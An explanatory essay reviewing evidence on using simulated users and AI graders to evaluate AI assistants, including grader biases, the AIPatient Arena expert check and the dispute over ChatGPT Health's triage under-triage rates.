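Dou and colleagues have the best evidence that simulated users and AI graders can replace people, at least for comparing assistants. They collected 909 conversations between people and nine models. With basic instructions, their simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. The researchers then gave the simulated users profiles of real participants, covering traits such as message length and reactions to suggestions. The simulated students' messages shrank to about 24 words. The correlation between ratings from simulated conversations and people's own ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from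 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

However, the researchers took each profile from a conversation the person had already had, so a developer would still need to recruit people first. The developer could then reuse their profiles to test later assistants more cheaply. The profiles would also need to come from a wide range of people, because experiences varied a lot. In 35% of the 34 pairs of people who used the same assistant on the same maths problem, only one person reached the right answer. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, simulated patients given the same case nearly always made the same choice.

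Other attempts to simulate users have been less successful. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 for how closely its behaviour, task success and survey answers matched people's. The best scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Four models specially trained to imitate users or characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2. More capable models weren't reliably better. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5. When the researchers told one simulated user to behave more like the human users, some of its habits became more human, but its total score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

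Unrealistic simulated users cause more trouble if a developer also trains the assistant on them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users and then tested the assistants with people. Performance with people differed from performance with the simulated users from training, and a similar gap appeared with new simulated users. Developers can therefore get an early warning of this gap, without recruiting people, by testing assistants on simulated users that weren't used in training.

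### What agreement with raters can prove

To check an AI grader, researchers have it score replies that people have already scored. They then compare the two sets of scores, using a correlation if the scores are on a scale or Cohen's kappa if they are categories.

Dou and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing between GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings of the same human conversations. These figures compare averages for 27 groups of about 17 conversations each, because ratings of single conversations are noisy. But averaging can also make a weak grader look strong. Suppose that its correlation with people is only 0.25 for single conversations, and that this comes entirely from real differences between the groups. The formula for averaging several raters then gives a correlation between group averages of:

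17 × 0.25 / (1 + 16 × 0.25) = 0.85

Such a grader could help rank assistants but would be nearly useless for finding one dangerous conversation.

High agreement also doesn't establish accuracy if the grader shares the raters' blind spots. Suppose that 100 replies to drug questions include 30 with an error. Lay raters accept all 70 correct replies, but also 20 of the wrong ones. The table compares a grader that has learned to judge exactly as they do with one that catches every error:

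| | Agreement with raters | Kappa | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader that judges as the raters do | 100% | 1.00 | 10 of 30 |
| Grader that catches every error | 80% | 0.41 | 30 of 30 |

A developer who chose the grader with the higher agreement would choose the worse one. To avoid this, the developer can plant errors in some replies, as McAleese and colleagues did with computer code, and count how many each grader finds.

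### Order, length and generosity

AI graders also have biases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of replies in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) found that asking a model to be wordy instead of concise could raise its win rate with a GPT-4 grader from 22.9% to 64.3%.

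Those graders are old, and newer ones may do better. A developer can check any grader by swapping the order of replies or padding them with repetition, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Dou and colleagues ran their paired comparisons in both orders. They also tested whether each of five models favoured replies from the same model and found no evidence of it, though they tested this only for tutoring and document writing.

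Newer AI graders can still give scores that are too high. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey that people answered after talking to the assistant. The model overestimated how human-like people found the assistant by 55% of the scale's range, and it also overestimated their willingness to use the assistant again. But it rated task success slightly lower than people did. A grader that inflates every assistant's score equally can still rank them correctly, but it will let too many pass a fixed standard.

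Another problem is that assistants can get very similar scores. When Dou and colleagues tested 18 assistants with their simulated users and grader, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for the writing conversations. In tutoring, Gemini 2.5 Pro got a higher rating than Mistral Large 2 (8.36 versus 8.08), although the simulated students reached the right answer less often with Gemini (48% versus 64%).

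An automatic check of the outcome avoids these biases but can also disagree with people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures. Sometimes the test was probably too strict, for example when an assistant correctly refused something the rules didn't allow. But a customer who can't see the database may not know that the assistant booked the wrong flight.

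### The expert check in AIPatient Arena

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used models for every part of a medical consultation. They built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 people. The model under test played the doctor and asked one question per turn, for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 then graded the consultation on eight qualities, subtracting points for listed faults such as repeating a question or failing to ask about allergies.

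The researchers then had 20 experts check the grader on 120 consultations, 30 from each of four models. Five experts reviewed each consultation, with a different group of five for each model. They read the grader's judgements next to the dialogue and rated from 1 to 5 how well these matched their own view. The median rating was between 4.20 and 4.95 for every model and quality.

These ratings fall in a very narrow range. For GPT-4o's consultations, the middle half of cases spanned at most 0.29 points on every quality. One reason is that the researchers averaged the experts' ratings for each case before taking the median, so a case can score well even if one expert objected strongly. The lowest median, 4.20, was for medication safety in GPT-4o's consultations, where a single expert's objection could matter a lot.

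The experts also saw the grader's verdict before giving their own. Jain and colleagues found that people often go along with an AI's verdict even when it is wrong, which may explain some of the experts' approval. The ratings show that experts found the judgements acceptable, but not that they would have made the same ones independently. They also can't show which model the grader worked best for, since one group of experts may have been more lenient than another. Niu and colleagues say that a formal analysis of agreement is still to come. It would help to have experts grade some consultations before seeing GPT-5's judgements, and to include some deliberately wrong judgements to see whether the experts rate them lower.

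### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency, an error called under-triage, in 51.6% of emergencies. The test used 60 cases, each with 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family played down the symptoms.

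The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 come from four cases. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 failures. Sixteen versions of one case provide much less evidence than 16 different emergencies, so little can be concluded from the figure about emergencies in general.

The format was also unlike ordinary use. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered. They used other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region.

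Their first study tested five models on 17 of their own cases. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher when the models answered patient-style messages freely. On an asthma case, three models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. An earlier version of the paper, which included only this study, attributed the errors to the format rather than the models' ability.

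The second study used the original 60 cases and six models, and the overall result went the other way:

| Format | Right level of care, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

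The free-text answers help explain the 50%. For the ketoacidosis message without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two AI graders, told to score only the main recommendation, usually marked this as C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they always chose D.

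Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that one percentage from one format is a poor measure of safety. They also accept that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it. But their results don't rule out a safety problem in ChatGPT Health. Their second study used only one of the 16 versions of each case, so it left out most of the variations in the original test, where reassurance from friends or family had pushed borderline advice towards less urgent care. In a smaller check with all 16 versions of two emergency cases and the exam-style prompt, GPT-5.2 always recommended emergency care, but Claude Opus did so only 16 times out of 32. Another model can therefore also have a high failure rate in the original format.

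The answer key is also disputed. A doctor who reviewed some of the replies didn't think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. If C were acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's failures would drop from 33 of the 64 responses to 5 (8%). One doctor's opinion isn't enough to overturn the key, but several doctors who hadn't seen the models' answers could review it.

Neither study involved patients, so neither can show whether people would mention the important symptoms, answer the assistant's questions or go to hospital. Advice to check ketones first may work well for someone who has a meter and reports the result, but it could be dangerous for someone who stops reading at "be seen today". Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the assistant can ask questions before making a recommendation. That would be a fairer test of the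 assistant, but it wouldn't show what patients do with the advice.

The evidence on newer models has the same gap. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk breathing problems, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The questions were scripted and there were only 50 high-risk responses per model, so these figures are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting harm to patients.

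### Screening before a human test

Simulated users are most useful for finding faults early. If an assistant books the wrong flight for a simulated customer who is polite and supplies every detail, it will probably do the same to real customers. Success with such an easy customer is much weaker evidence that the assistant will succeed with real ones. Failures also need some checking, since people sometimes completed the shop tasks that simulated users never completed.

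Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard ones. If the assistants rank differently with people, the developer shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking. Simulated users are also good for checking whether an update has broken something, as long as the developer uses the same ones for both versions.

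Developers can similarly use AI graders to choose which conversations experts should read first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that their two graders disagreed on 11.5% of free answers, and a developer could send such cases to a doctor. The doctor should also read a random sample of the conversations that both graders passed, because both graders can miss the same error.

The evidence doesn't support using simulated users or AI graders to estimate how many patients will choose the right care, or to determine whether an assistant serves some groups worse than others or whether people would do better without it. A developer who wants to make claims about any of these has to test the assistant with people.
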